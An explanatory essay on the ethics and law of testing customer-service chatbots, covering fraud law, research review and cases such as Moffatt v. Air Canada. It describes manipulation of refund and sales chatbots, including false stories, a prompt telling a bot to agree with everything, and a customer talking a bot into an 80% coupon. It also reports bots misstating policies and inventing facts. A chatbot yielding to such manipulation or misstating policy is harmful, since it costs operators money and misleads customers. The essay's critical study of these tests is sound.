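At an American university, a researcher who wants to study people generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects human subjects. Federal rules define a human subject as a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information or biological samples. Neither a headphone shop nor its chatbot meets that definition, so a board could decide in good faith that a refund test is outside its authority, even if the test would cost the shop thousands of dollars.

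Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed contributions to Linux, the free operating system, under false pretences to test whether the volunteers who maintain it would notice. The university's review board had decided that this was not human research, but the volunteers, who had spent their time checking the submissions, disagreed. In April 2021 a leading maintainer barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew their paper from the conference that had accepted it.

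The Menlo Report gives computer scientists guidance for such cases. The US Department of Homeland Security published it in 2012 to adapt the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing. It keeps three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under the report, researchers should also consider everyone their work might affect, including the owners of the systems.

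In the headphone refund case, respect for persons raises the question of consent, including from any support worker who might have to join the chat. Beneficence requires the tester to weigh what the public would learn against the $100 and the staff time, and to reduce both where possible. Justice concerns who bears the burden, so a tester would have trouble justifying the choice of a small shop for its weak controls and lack of lawyers. Respect for law and public interest calls for the tester to check the law beforehand and be open about the methods afterwards.

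The Menlo Report is guidance, so a researcher can ignore it, but conferences have some power to enforce similar standards. USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences in the field, has required every submitted paper to discuss ethics since 2025, and its reviewers can reject work on ethical grounds. But they review the work after the test, when the shop has already lost its money. Journalists and companies that don't publish in academic venues may face no outside review at all.

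A board's approval also doesn't replace the operator's permission. In *Sandvig*, Wilson and Mislove had their board's approval for fake accounts that would still have broken the websites' rules. A tester who wants a useful review should ask the board, or a colleague with no stake in the result, to look specifically at losses to the company. The reviewer needs to know the largest sum at risk, who will pay it back, and what will make the tester stop.

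### Mystery shoppers and test purchases

Shops have long dealt with mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers and report on the service. The staff don't know who the shopper is, but the company that owns the shop has usually commissioned the visit. The agency typically repays the cost of a required purchase up to a limit. The shopper often keeps the purchase as part of the pay, but takes it back if the assignment is to test the returns desk.

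Keeping the shampoo is fine because the company that bears the cost has agreed to it. The same arrangement would work for a refund chatbot. A senior manager could authorise a test within the next three months, set a limit of $200, and tell nobody in customer service. The chatbot's settings would stay the same, and the people running it would neither expect the tester nor know who it was.

Regulators don't need the shop's agreement. An EU regulation of 2017 requires each member state to give its consumer authorities the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary, and to inspect, take apart or test what they buy. British trading standards officers can make test purchases too. The authority pays for the goods and may need to keep them as evidence. The law limits how officials use these powers, and courts can review their use. Private testers have no such powers, even if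 their project is meant to serve the public.

Test purchases also differ from refund tests in what the shop receives, which makes them a poor precedent. A regulator who buys a toaster pays the shop for it, but a tester who talks their way into a refund takes the shop's money and gives nothing in exchange. To leave the shop in a comparable position, the tester would have to repay the refund and any fees, and the shop would still have provided staff time for free.

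### Testing a company that would say no

Much of the case for testing without consent comes from research on discrimination. To find out whether a landlord turns away black applicants, investigators send two applicants who match in everything but race. This only works if the landlord doesn't know it's a test, and companies that discriminate are unlikely to agree to one anyway. EFF points out that the federal government uses such tests offline, while researchers who tried to do the same online feared prosecution.

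This argument is strong, but it applies only partly to refunds. Discrimination harms the applicants, and the company has a reason to hide it. If a chatbot gives refunds to anyone with a sad story, the main victim is the company. The company could reasonably reply that it would rather find its own flaws, or that it already knows about this one and accepts the losses because arguing with honest customers would cost more. Outsiders have a better claim to know about a flaw that hurts somebody else, for example if the chatbot promises refunds that never arrive, treats customers differently by name or dialect, or gives away another person's gift card.

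The operator's right to refuse has limits too. In *Sandvig*, the government compared a website to private land, whose owner may exclude anyone. Bates found the comparison imperfect because the internet is open by design and people constantly move between sites. But he was deciding what should count as a crime, and a shop can still close a tester's account or ask them to leave. An ethical tester needs a better reason than curiosity about the chatbot to override that request.

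Wilson and Mislove's plan is a reasonable model for what a tester can do without consent. They had a question of public importance, intended to pay for the services they used, and labelled their job postings as fictitious so that no real job seeker would waste time on them. A refund tester can copy most of this but usually not the labels. Telling a chatbot that a complaint is fictitious changes the story being tested, so a refund test without consent nearly always depends on deceiving the company.

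## False statements to a chatbot: deception and fraud

No general law forbids lying to a chatbot or a person, but lying to get something of value is often fraud. A tester who falsely reports a broken parcel to see whether a shop will pay $100 comes close to fraud.

Xiao and colleagues define deception in security research as a false or misleading statement that a researcher, or a system the researcher controls, makes about their identity, intentions or methods to another party or a system that party controls. The purpose must be to learn about a system, gain access to it or measure how it responds to the deception. The story about the broken parcel meets this definition, and would still meet it if an AI agent told the story, since the tester controls the agent.

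Money isn't part of this definition. The tester may see the $100 as a by-product of finding out whether the chatbot pays, and much of the legal argument is about whether a court would agree.

The definition grew out of the team's planned study of online age checks. Participants were to wear simple disguises and present various identity cards to see whether commercial age-verification systems would accept them. The researchers worked with a law clinic and made sure that their equipment would never enter a system without authorisation, which dealt with the CFAA, the federal hacking law. But the participants would still have been showing false information to a company's system to get past it, which raised a question of fraud. The government identity cards made this worse, though they weren't the whole problem. Xiao and colleagues then found similar deception in much of computer science, from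 fake social media accounts to prompts in which the researcher pretends to be someone else.

### What prosecutors have to prove

Wire fraud is the broadest federal fraud offence in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023) applies to anyone who devises a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property through false statements, and sends an interstate or foreign communication to carry it out. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

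According to Xiao and colleagues, prosecutors must prove four things to establish wire fraud. The first is a material deception, roughly a false statement that a reasonable person would think important when deciding what to do. "My parcel arrived broken" is material if the shop pays for broken parcels, but a false first name might not be. The second is an intent to defraud. The third is the use of an interstate wire, radio or television communication. Messages to an online chatbot will usually satisfy this, because some courts count any message sent over the internet and others infer that it crossed a state line if the relevant server was out of state. The fourth is a scheme that would have deprived the victim of money or property if it had succeeded.

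The offence in wire fraud is the scheme, so the fraud doesn't have to succeed. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch compared the offence to an attempt. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended someone to rely on the lie, but they needn't show that anyone did. A scammer who tells a chatbot a false story may therefore have committed wire fraud even if the chatbot refuses to pay. So a tester can't rely on the chatbot's refusal as a defence, and has to show that their intention was different from the scammer's.

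In a 2006 guide to phishing research, Jakobsson and Myers took "defraud" to mean taking advantage of someone, and concluded that researchers don't commit fraud because they don't intend to benefit. Xiao and colleagues think the question is harder than that, and the Supreme Court's decisions on what counts as property support them.

### Money, secrets and the truth

In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked the contents of an influential investment column to people who traded on them before publication. Although the newspaper lost no money, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the paper's confidential business information was property and that the leakers had deprived the paper of its exclusive use.

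A tester could therefore face legal trouble without receiving any money. Most of the hidden chatbot instructions that Kaya and colleagues extracted were minor variations on ready-made templates, so few of them would have been valuable secrets. Instructions that set out the largest credit a chatbot may give could be, and the legal risk is greater if the tester lies to get them and then publishes them. Publication matters because in *United States v. Czubinski* (1997) a federal appeals court found no scheme to defraud where someone had browsed confidential records out of curiosity and never used them.

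In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that a lie takes property from its target by depriving it of valuable information. *Carpenter* might seem to imply that any lie to a company does this, because it deprives the company of the truth, and some federal courts had accepted a version of the argument for decades. The defendant, a construction executive, had helped to rig the bidding for state-funded projects in Buffalo, New York, and his company won a $750 million contract. Prosecutors said he had deprived the body awarding the contract of information it needed to make its decision. The justices unanimously held that this kind of information wasn't property, and warned that under the prosecutors' theory "almost any deceptive act could be criminal".

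The two cases differ in who owned the information. The newspaper owned its column, whereas the body in Buffalo had only lacked some facts it would have liked to know. A shop that doesn't know its customer is a researcher is in the same position as the body in Buffalo, so after *Ciminelli*, a tester who hides their profession hasn't committed wire fraud by that alone.

*Kousisis*, decided two years later, was less favorable to testers. Stamatios Kousisis and his employer had won contracts to paint a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by promising to buy their supplies from a disadvantaged business, which in fact only passed invoices along for a fee. They painted well, made a gross profit of over $20 million, and argued that the state had received what it paid for. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that someone who lies to bring about a transaction can be guilty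 even without meaning to leave the victim worse off. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the victims' injury in such cases as having spent money in reliance on lies.

A tester can therefore commit fraud without causing a loss, even if they plan to repay every cent. In a footnote, the Court added that a fraud is complete once the defendant has induced the victim to part with property under materially false pretences, so returning the property later doesn't undo the fraud.

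But the Court also repeated a rule that could help testers, which is that the victim's money or property must have been the "aim" of the deception and not an "incidental byproduct". A tester can argue that the aim was to learn how the chatbot behaves. Prosecutors would reply that the test plan included receiving the refund, and that a person can aim to obtain money they intend to give back. The tester has a good argument if the plan ended once the chatbot promised the refund, but a much weaker one if the experiment required the refund to be paid.

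Two justices wrote separately about lies they thought shouldn't be crimes. Gorsuch imagined a babysitter who conceals an old burglary conviction, gets the job and does it very well. In his view she hasn't committed fraud, because the parents received what they bargained for. His rule would protect a tester who buys headphones at full price under a false name, but not one who lies to get a refund, since the shop receives nothing for its $100.

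Justice Clarence Thomas wanted courts to be demanding about materiality. He noted that if the government regularly pays a type of claim despite knowing that the claimant broke a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. It would be a stretch for a tester to make the same argument about a shop that knowingly pays doubtful complaints because arguing would cost more. Such a shop knows that some complaints are false but doesn't know that the tester's is one of them, and it would presumably refuse to pay if it knew.

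### Reporters who lied to get in

Xiao and colleagues look for guidance in court cases about undercover journalists, who were deceiving companies long before chatbot testers were. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), reporters took a hidden camera into an eye doctor's offices. A federal appeals court rejected the civil fraud claim against them, partly because their only scheme was "to expose publicly any bad practices" they discovered.

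That reasoning fits a tester who suspects that a chatbot cheats customers out of refunds. It fits less well when the chatbot gives customers too much, which is careless but not obviously the kind of bad practice the court had in mind. The reasoning also concerned a civil claim, and other courts have been less favorable to journalists. In *Dietemann v. Time* (1971), a court upheld a privacy claim over a hidden camera in a home office.

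The free-speech cases suggest a rough distinction between lying to look at something and lying to take something. Idaho had made it a crime to use misrepresentation to enter a food production facility or to get a job in one. A federal appeals court struck down the ban on lying to enter but kept the ban on lying to get a job. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, while repeating that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. In an early ruling in the *Sandvig* case, over fake profiles on hiring websites, the judge recognised a constitutional interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting" one's identity to a website, but a tester who took $100 would have trouble showing that the misrepresentation was harmless.

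Fake documents carry additional risks. Separate federal laws cover false identity documents and payment-card numbers, and an advocacy group that used a fake ID to get into a Planned Parenthood conference had to face a racketeering claim. Most refund tests don't need a prop, but Xiao and colleagues suggest that researchers who do need one should copy film-makers, who try to make props that are convincing only in their intended scene.

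### The fraud offence in the hacking law

The CFAA has its own fraud offence, section 1030(a)(4). It applies to anyone who knowingly and with intent to defraud accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and thereby furthers the fraud and obtains "anything of value". Practically any computer connected to the internet counts as a protected computer.

"Anything of value" is broad enough that even a $5 discount code could satisfy it. The one exception covers a fraud whose only object and proceeds are the use of the computer itself, if that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. This exception might cover someone who tricks a shop's chatbot into doing unrelated work, but it would not cover someone who gets a voucher.

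The access requirement is more useful to a refund tester. Under *Van Buren*, telling a false story in a public chat window probably isn't unauthorised access, but logging into another customer's account to claim that customer's refund would be. Stopping at a promise also helps more here than under the wire fraud law, because the full CFAA offence requires obtaining something, although the CFAA also punishes attempts. The Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security research covers this offence but not wire fraud.

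### The Fraud Act in Britain

The *Fraud Act 2006*, whose main offences apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in Scotland, is in some ways stricter than the American case law. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain for themselves or someone else, to cause a loss to another, or to expose another to a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. The maximum sentence is ten years.

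Fraud by false representation does not require anyone to believe the lie or lose anything by it. Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006 extends the offence to statements made to a machine that can "receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no person is involved, so a tester cannot argue that only a human being can receive a false representation. Parliament was thinking of people who type numbers into machines, but the words describe a customer-service chatbot almost perfectly.

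American law is less explicit. Prosecutors treated deceiving computers as wire fraud in their case against Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk from the database JSTOR while switching network addresses. Swartz died before trial, so the case never tested the theory.

Section 5 of the British Act limits gain and loss to money and other property, but "property" includes intangible things such as a legal right to payment, and the gain or loss can be temporary. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Fraud Act 2006*, confirms that the offences don't require an intent to deprive anyone permanently. A tester who plans to return a refund after an hour still intends a gain.

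The tester's main remaining defence is that they weren't dishonest. Since *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), English courts first establish what the defendant knew or believed, then decide whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest, even if the defendant didn't realise they would. A jury might well sympathise with a researcher who wrote down a plan, took one small voucher and reported it the same day. But it could still find the researcher dishonest, because the Act contains no exemption for research.

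The Act also covers preparation. Section 6 makes it an offence to possess any "article" for use in connection with a fraud, and section 7 makes it an offence to make or supply one. Articles include programs and electronic data. A file of invented complaints could therefore be an article if the use its owner intends is itself a fraud.

### One voucher under both laws

Suppose a tester has a ticket for a flight that left on time. They tell the airline's chatbot that the airline cancelled the flight, to see whether it will offer a $200 voucher. The airline hasn't agreed to the test. In the first version, the tester stops once the chatbot offers the voucher. In the second, the tester receives the voucher but doesn't use it. In the third, the tester spends it on another ticket and then pays the airline $200.

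| Where it ends | US federal law | Fraud Act 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only | The tester has obtained no voucher. Wire fraud is still possible if they planned to get one | Fraud is possible if they intended a gain, or a loss or risk of loss to the airline |
| Voucher unused | The tester has obtained something of value. The dispute is about whether it was their aim | A temporary gain is enough, and the airline is at risk until the voucher expires or someone cancels it |
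| Voucher spent, $200 repaid | Repayment doesn't undo a completed fraud | Temporary gain and loss both count. Repayment is evidence about dishonesty |

In all three versions, the crucial moment is when the tester sends the false message. Two testers might both stop at the offer. One wrote down beforehand that the test would end there, while the other meant to fly to Lisbon on the voucher but lost their nerve. Neither has taken anything, and the airline's logs are identical, but only the second set out to obtain property by lying. Declining the voucher is evidence that a tester planned to stop there, but not proof, because the second tester declined it too.

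Even the careful tester faces some legal risk in Britain. If the chatbot's words bind the airline under contract law, the offer itself may create a legal right to $200, which would count as property. If the tester knew that the chatbot might issue vouchers automatically, prosecutors could also argue that the tester intended to expose the airline to a risk of loss. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but the tester would be relying on prosecutors' discretion.

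An American court would probably reject the argument that the unused voucher wasn't the airline's property because it didn't exist until the chatbot created it. Wire fraud covers only what was property in the victim's hands, and a lawyer could cite the Supreme Court's holding that a gaming licence isn't property while the state still holds it. But the state issues a gaming licence as a regulator, whereas a voucher is a claim on the airline's own revenue.

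Repayment matters more under other rules. Section 11 of the Fraud Act, which covers obtaining services dishonestly, applies only to someone who intends not to pay in full, so a tester who always planned to pay for the flight shouldn't be guilty under it. In the United States, a company suing for the tort of deceit has to show an actual economic loss, as the Supreme Court explained in *Kousisis*. An airline that has recovered its $200 and any costs would have little to sue for.

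The most useful evidence therefore predates the test. A dated plan that sets a limit and specifies when the tester will stop and how they will return anything they receive is much more convincing than a refund sent after the airline's lawyers have written. Xiao and colleagues also advise researchers to consult a lawyer and to remember that the same risk is more serious for some people than for others. A foreign graduate student might lose their visa over an accusation of fraud that a tenured professor can survive.

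### Who is wronged by a lie to a machine?

A person who puts a metal disc into a vending machine instead of a coin doesn't wrong the machine, but its owner still loses a bar of chocolate.

Most people would probably say that lying to a support chatbot doesn't wrong it, even though it apologises when it makes a mistake. Lying to a person can betray their trust, or manipulate them into a choice they wouldn't have made if they had known the truth. A chatbot probably has no trust to betray and no stake in the choice. This view may need revising if AI systems turn out to have interests, but even then an invented story about a cancelled flight would be a minor wrong.

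Xiao and colleagues likewise consider deceiving a machine less of a problem than deceiving a person, but they note that deceiving people indirectly is still deceiving people. This applies to much refund testing. The operator has told the chatbot to act on what customers report, as it might tell a clerk to, so a false report misleads the operator whether or not a human reads it. A human probably will read it too, since an employee may review the claim later or take over the chat partway through. The tester is then lying to someone who can be wronged, and should either stop or have a good reason to continue.

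If a company complains about a tester's question to its chatbot, the tester can fairly reply that the company chose to let an easily fooled chatbot control its money. That is a poor defence for keeping the $200 the chatbot granted, because people still own property they fail to protect.

Xiao and colleagues consider deception in security research justifiable if no less deceptive method would work, the study is valuable enough to warrant the lie, and bystanders face little or no harm. Some research ethicists would not allow deception under any conditions. Bystanders can include other customers. If enough testers falsely claim that their flights were cancelled, the airline may start demanding proof from everyone, including passengers whose flights really were cancelled.

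### Testing without a lie

Testers often lie when a true statement would do. A tester who wants to know whether an airline's chatbot gives vouchers to passengers who aren't entitled to them can say truthfully that the flight left on time and ask for a voucher anyway. If the chatbot grants one, the tester has the answer without deceiving anyone. The result is also more damaging to the airline than one obtained by lying, because the airline can't say that the chatbot was misled. The tester still has to deal with the voucher, but there is no false statement to support an accusation of fraud.

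A tester could also check whether the chatbot pays without asking for proof by recruiting passengers whose flights the airline really did cancel. The passengers would submit their claims, and the tester would record whether the chatbot requested any evidence. The airline would pay only what it already owed.

This method has one serious weakness. The chatbot may have looked up the flight in the airline's records without mentioning it, in which case it would have paid the true claim and refused a false one. An outsider can't tell a chatbot that checks silently from one that doesn't check at all until somebody makes a false claim. This is probably the best case for lying, but it justifies only a false statement about something the company can verify from its own records, made for the smallest sum that would answer the question. It does not justify making up a story about a dying grandmother.

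The gentlest method is to ask an openly hypothetical question, such as what the airline would offer a passenger after a cancellation, and compare the answer with the published policy. This works well for finding out whether the chatbot misstates the rules, the error most likely to hurt other customers. The tester learns little about how the chatbot would handle a real claim, because a hypothetical passenger has no booking to look up and the chatbot has no reason to use the voucher tool.

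The operator could remove most of the difficulty by providing a test mode in which the tester gives the chatbot the same false story and it reports what it would have paid. Xiao and colleagues recommend arrangements of this kind, in which the researcher receives only the answer. The tester would still tell the chatbot something untrue, but with the operator's agreement and without receiving a voucher.

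## When a chatbot's promise binds the company, and the case for accepting it

Suppose a tester truthfully tells an airline's chatbot that their flight left on time, asks for a $200 voucher anyway, and is promised one, but never uses it. Whether the airline now owes them $200 depends on contract and consumer law, and this matters even if the tester doesn't want the money. If the promise is binding, the test has left the airline with a debt, which the tester may not have intended when they decided not to use the voucher. If the promise isn't binding, a screenshot of the chat proves only that the chatbot made it, and a headline saying that the airline gives vouchers to anyone who asks would be wrong.

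English and American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives or promises something in return. A voucher offered purely out of goodwill may therefore not bind the airline, but a discount on a new ticket might, because the passenger pays the reduced price. Even then, an advertised price is usually just an invitation to place an order, which the seller can refuse. When a chatbot quotes one customer a price and agrees to it, the exchange is closer to a binding offer than an advertisement is. It is hard to say how much closer, because courts have decided so few of these cases and the best-known one wasn't decided under contract law.

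### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee explained when to apply.

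Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduction on November 17. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He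 found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher. Rivers added the two tickets up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and made another $10 slip in working out the reduced fare. (Moffatt had the first sum right, and Rivers corrected it.)

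In effect, Moffatt got most of the discount the chatbot had described. But the tribunal was compensating a customer for a loss, not enforcing a promise, and a tester would struggle to win on the same grounds. A tester who has read the bereavement policy to catch the chatbot breaking it can't claim to have believed the chatbot, and one who buys no ticket has lost nothing. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada might have done better if it had given the tribunal a copy of the contract terms it relied on.

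### What courts and regulators have decided since

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, rejected a similar defence from a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's chatbot had said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they weren't. When asked more questions, it gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued, and the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material had contained no such errors.

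The judges held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct. After the complaint, the company had easily fixed the problem by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", which the judges took as proof that it controlled the chatbot. The company also argued that customers check what they read and know that chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

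The court didn't decide whether a company is also responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions in this case were neutral. A tester's evidence is therefore more likely to hold up if the questions are as neutral as possible. The ruling may still change, since the court allowed an appeal. It also concerned false statements rather than promises, as did a Munich ruling a month later, which Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

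Regulators have taken much the same position as these courts. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is as responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. But the guidance is about protecting customers. Its refund example is an agent that gives people too little because it overlooks an extended returns policy, and the guidance doesn't discuss agents that give too much.

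Katie Hass, who runs Utah's consumer protection division, says in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" won't excuse deceptive practices, and compares it with the old excuse of a rogue salesperson. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American court decision like the Canadian and German ones as of June 2026. But it points to a 2025 California law that stops companies from arguing in civil cases that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Companies there can still present evidence about causation and the other side's share of the fault, which is what a shop would do if a tester tried to enforce a discount.

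A court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a chatbot's promise. A man had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own information, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

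He lost, and Sixth Tone reports that neither side appealed. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives the court's reasons. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't make a binding promise or act as anyone's agent. The developer hadn't used the chatbot to communicate its own intentions, and had never said it would stand behind what the chatbot wrote. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave the man good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

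Some of this reasoning would be hard to apply to a shop. The developer offered a tool for writing and looking things up, whereas a shop that gives its chatbot a refund tool uses it to communicate decisions to customers. The point about reliance applies much better, because a tester rarely relies on what the chatbot says.

### Offers that the customer knows are mistakes

Generally, a customer who knows that an offer is a mistake can't hold the company to it. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound after negotiating per skin. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have got them for roughly a third of the expected price. The judge found that the buyer must have realised the price was a mistake, so the buyer lost.

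Singapore's courts applied the rule to an online shop in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*. In January 2003 the shop's website listed a laser printer at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, and the shop's computer automatically confirmed the orders. In 2005 the Court of Appeal held that the buyers had known about the error and that there was no contract.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, includes a rule that is especially relevant to testers. A party can cancel a contract over its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault for causing it, unless the party who made the mistake bears the risk of it. An honest customer might argue that a shop takes on that risk when it lets a chatbot set prices.

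The rule also doesn't release a shop from a discount it meant its chatbot to offer, such as 20% off, even if the shop later regrets it. Nor can a customer always tell that a discount is a mistake. A Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 is an obvious mistake, but the seller may have intended a 7% discount on a used car. Some shops install chatbots to haggle with customers. Fortune (2024) describes one called Nibble, which is used mainly for old stock and expensive goods.

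Most testers are badly placed to enforce a chatbot's offer because they usually know that it breaks the company's policy, and they have often caused the mistake. Chris Bakke was offered a Tahoe for $1 only after he told the chatbot to agree with everything. If the tester lied, the company can normally cancel the deal for that reason too, whether or not the lie amounts to fraud. The passenger who admitted that their flight left on time is in a better position because they only asked, but they still knew that the airline owed them nothing.

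Getting an AI agent to ask instead probably wouldn't help a tester enforce a mistaken price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), computers had automatically traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, and it let the trades stand because he hadn't foreseen the other side's mistake. A tester who sends out an agent to find prices that a company never meant to offer could hardly claim not to have foreseen such a mistake.

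In a test, a believable offer, such as $40 for a late parcel, is better evidence of what the chatbot could cost the company than an absurd one, because it might well bind the company if an honest customer received it. An absurd offer gets attention, but the company can easily disown it.

### Eighty per cent off

On 6 February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for advice on r/LegalAdviceUK, a Reddit forum. Hinojosa retells the post in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The post gives only the owner's account, and the customer might describe things differently.

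According to the owner, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout didn't accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code wasn't valid. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the customer had hoped to pay about £1,600.

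The chatbot had offered this discount but never issued it, because it had no authority to grant discounts and the shop's system didn't recognise the code. The customer's best argument would have been "apparent authority". Under this rule, a business can be bound by what it leads customers to believe its agent may do, regardless of its private instructions to the agent. Hinojosa wants courts to apply the rule to chatbots, since customers can't see those instructions.

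That seems right for someone who asks a question and gets a wrong answer, but it is much less convincing for someone who has spent an hour pushing up a discount and then finds that the checkout won't accept the code. By then, most people would suspect that the shop hadn't agreed to the discount. Hinojosa also thinks the customer's behaviour made the case easier to resolve.

A tester in the same position would have had their answer as soon as the checkout rejected the code. If they had gone on to place the order, they would have learned only how the owner handles a strange order, and they would have frightened the owner and created a refund for the owner to process.

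### Why not just take it?

One can reasonably argue that the shop should have paid, and that a tester may accept whatever a chatbot offers. The company chose to use a chatbot instead of hiring someone to answer customers, presumably because it expected software to be cheaper. The CMA recommends AI agents as a way to make a business more efficient. If the company keeps the savings, it seems fair for it to also pay when the chatbot offers too much. Giacomelli, the BMW owner in Toronto whose dealership withdrew its chatbot's offer, told reporters that companies replacing employees with AI "need to be honoring what that AI says", according to The Drive.

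Companies also work hard to persuade their customers. The law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes a hypothetical agent that tells a shopper 78,000 similar people have seen a product and only three units are left, and presents this as an extension of tactics that online shops already use. A company that sells this way has weak grounds to complain when a customer talks its chatbot into a discount.

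If a company can cancel its chatbot's generous mistakes without paying anything, it has little reason to spend money preventing them. The same chatbot may also refuse refunds that customers are owed, and few customers will spend fifteen months pursuing about $800, as Moffatt did. The company would then profit from the errors that hurt customers and cancel those that help them. Hinojosa argues that letting businesses disown their chatbots' promises would encourage them to use poor chatbots. On this view, a tester who redeems the voucher helps other customers by giving the company a reason to fix the chatbot.

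Most of this argument, however, assumes an innocent customer. It makes sense for the company to bear the loss when the customer had no way of knowing that the chatbot was wrong, but the tester did know, and may have lied to cause the mistake. A company that installs a chatbot accepts that the chatbot will sometimes make errors with ordinary customers, but that doesn't mean it has agreed to pay everyone who deliberately causes one.

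The point about sales tactics is even weaker. Someone who bought a coat because of a false stock warning has a complaint against that shop about that coat, but that doesn't entitle a researcher who was never fooled by the warning to $200 from an airline.

The argument about incentives is better, but it works only if the loss is large enough for the company to notice. A $200 voucher won't change an airline's budget. A loss of £6,400 would get a small shop's attention, but the owner on Reddit found out about the flaw without paying it. A private report can alert a company to a flaw too, and if the company ignores it, the tester can publish. If the chatbot also cheats customers, the tester can go to a regulator such as the CMA, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

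Even if the company deserves to lose the money, that doesn't mean the tester deserves it. Some of the cost may also fall on staff or other customers, who had no say in choosing the chatbot.

### The honest customer

Giacomelli's case is useful because he behaved in some ways like a tester. The chatbot, Quinn, had offered him C$27,162.79. According to The Autopian, he then tried asking for C$28,000, and Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in that afternoon to settle it. (In traditional contract law, a counteroffer ends the original offer, so he may not have had an enforceable deal at the lower price.)

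But Giacomelli wanted to sell his car and had no particular reason to think the price was wrong. The dealership's sales manager said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the amount he owed as the amount the dealership would pay. Giacomelli hadn't caused that error, and he was offering a real car in return. The dealership eventually honoured its first offer. Whether or not it had a legal duty to do so, he had a good moral claim to the money, and haggling for a little more didn't weaken that claim.

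A tester can also be an honest customer. If a researcher's headphones really arrived broken, the shop owes them whatever its policy and the law provide, even if they are also testing its chatbot. If the policy gives customers $40 for the damage and the chatbot, after some encouragement, gives the researcher $100, they are entitled to the $40 as a customer. But they got the other $60 by testing, and they knew when they asked for it that the shop had never meant to pay it.

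## Declining, cancelling, repaying or keeping the benefit

The researcher with the broken headphones could have given up the extra $60 at several points. They could have told the chatbot that $40 was enough, let it issue $100 and asked the shop to cancel the difference, or spent the $100 and sent $60 back. They could also have kept the extra money. Up to a point, letting the transaction go further gives a tester better evidence, but it also makes the shop rely more on the tester's honesty.

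### Stopping at the offer

A tester who stops at the offer saves the transcript and turns the benefit down in writing. Refusing is better than not replying, because silence may leave a case open in the shop's support queue, and a believable promise might bind the company. The tester should also check the account over the next few days in case the refund tool ran anyway.

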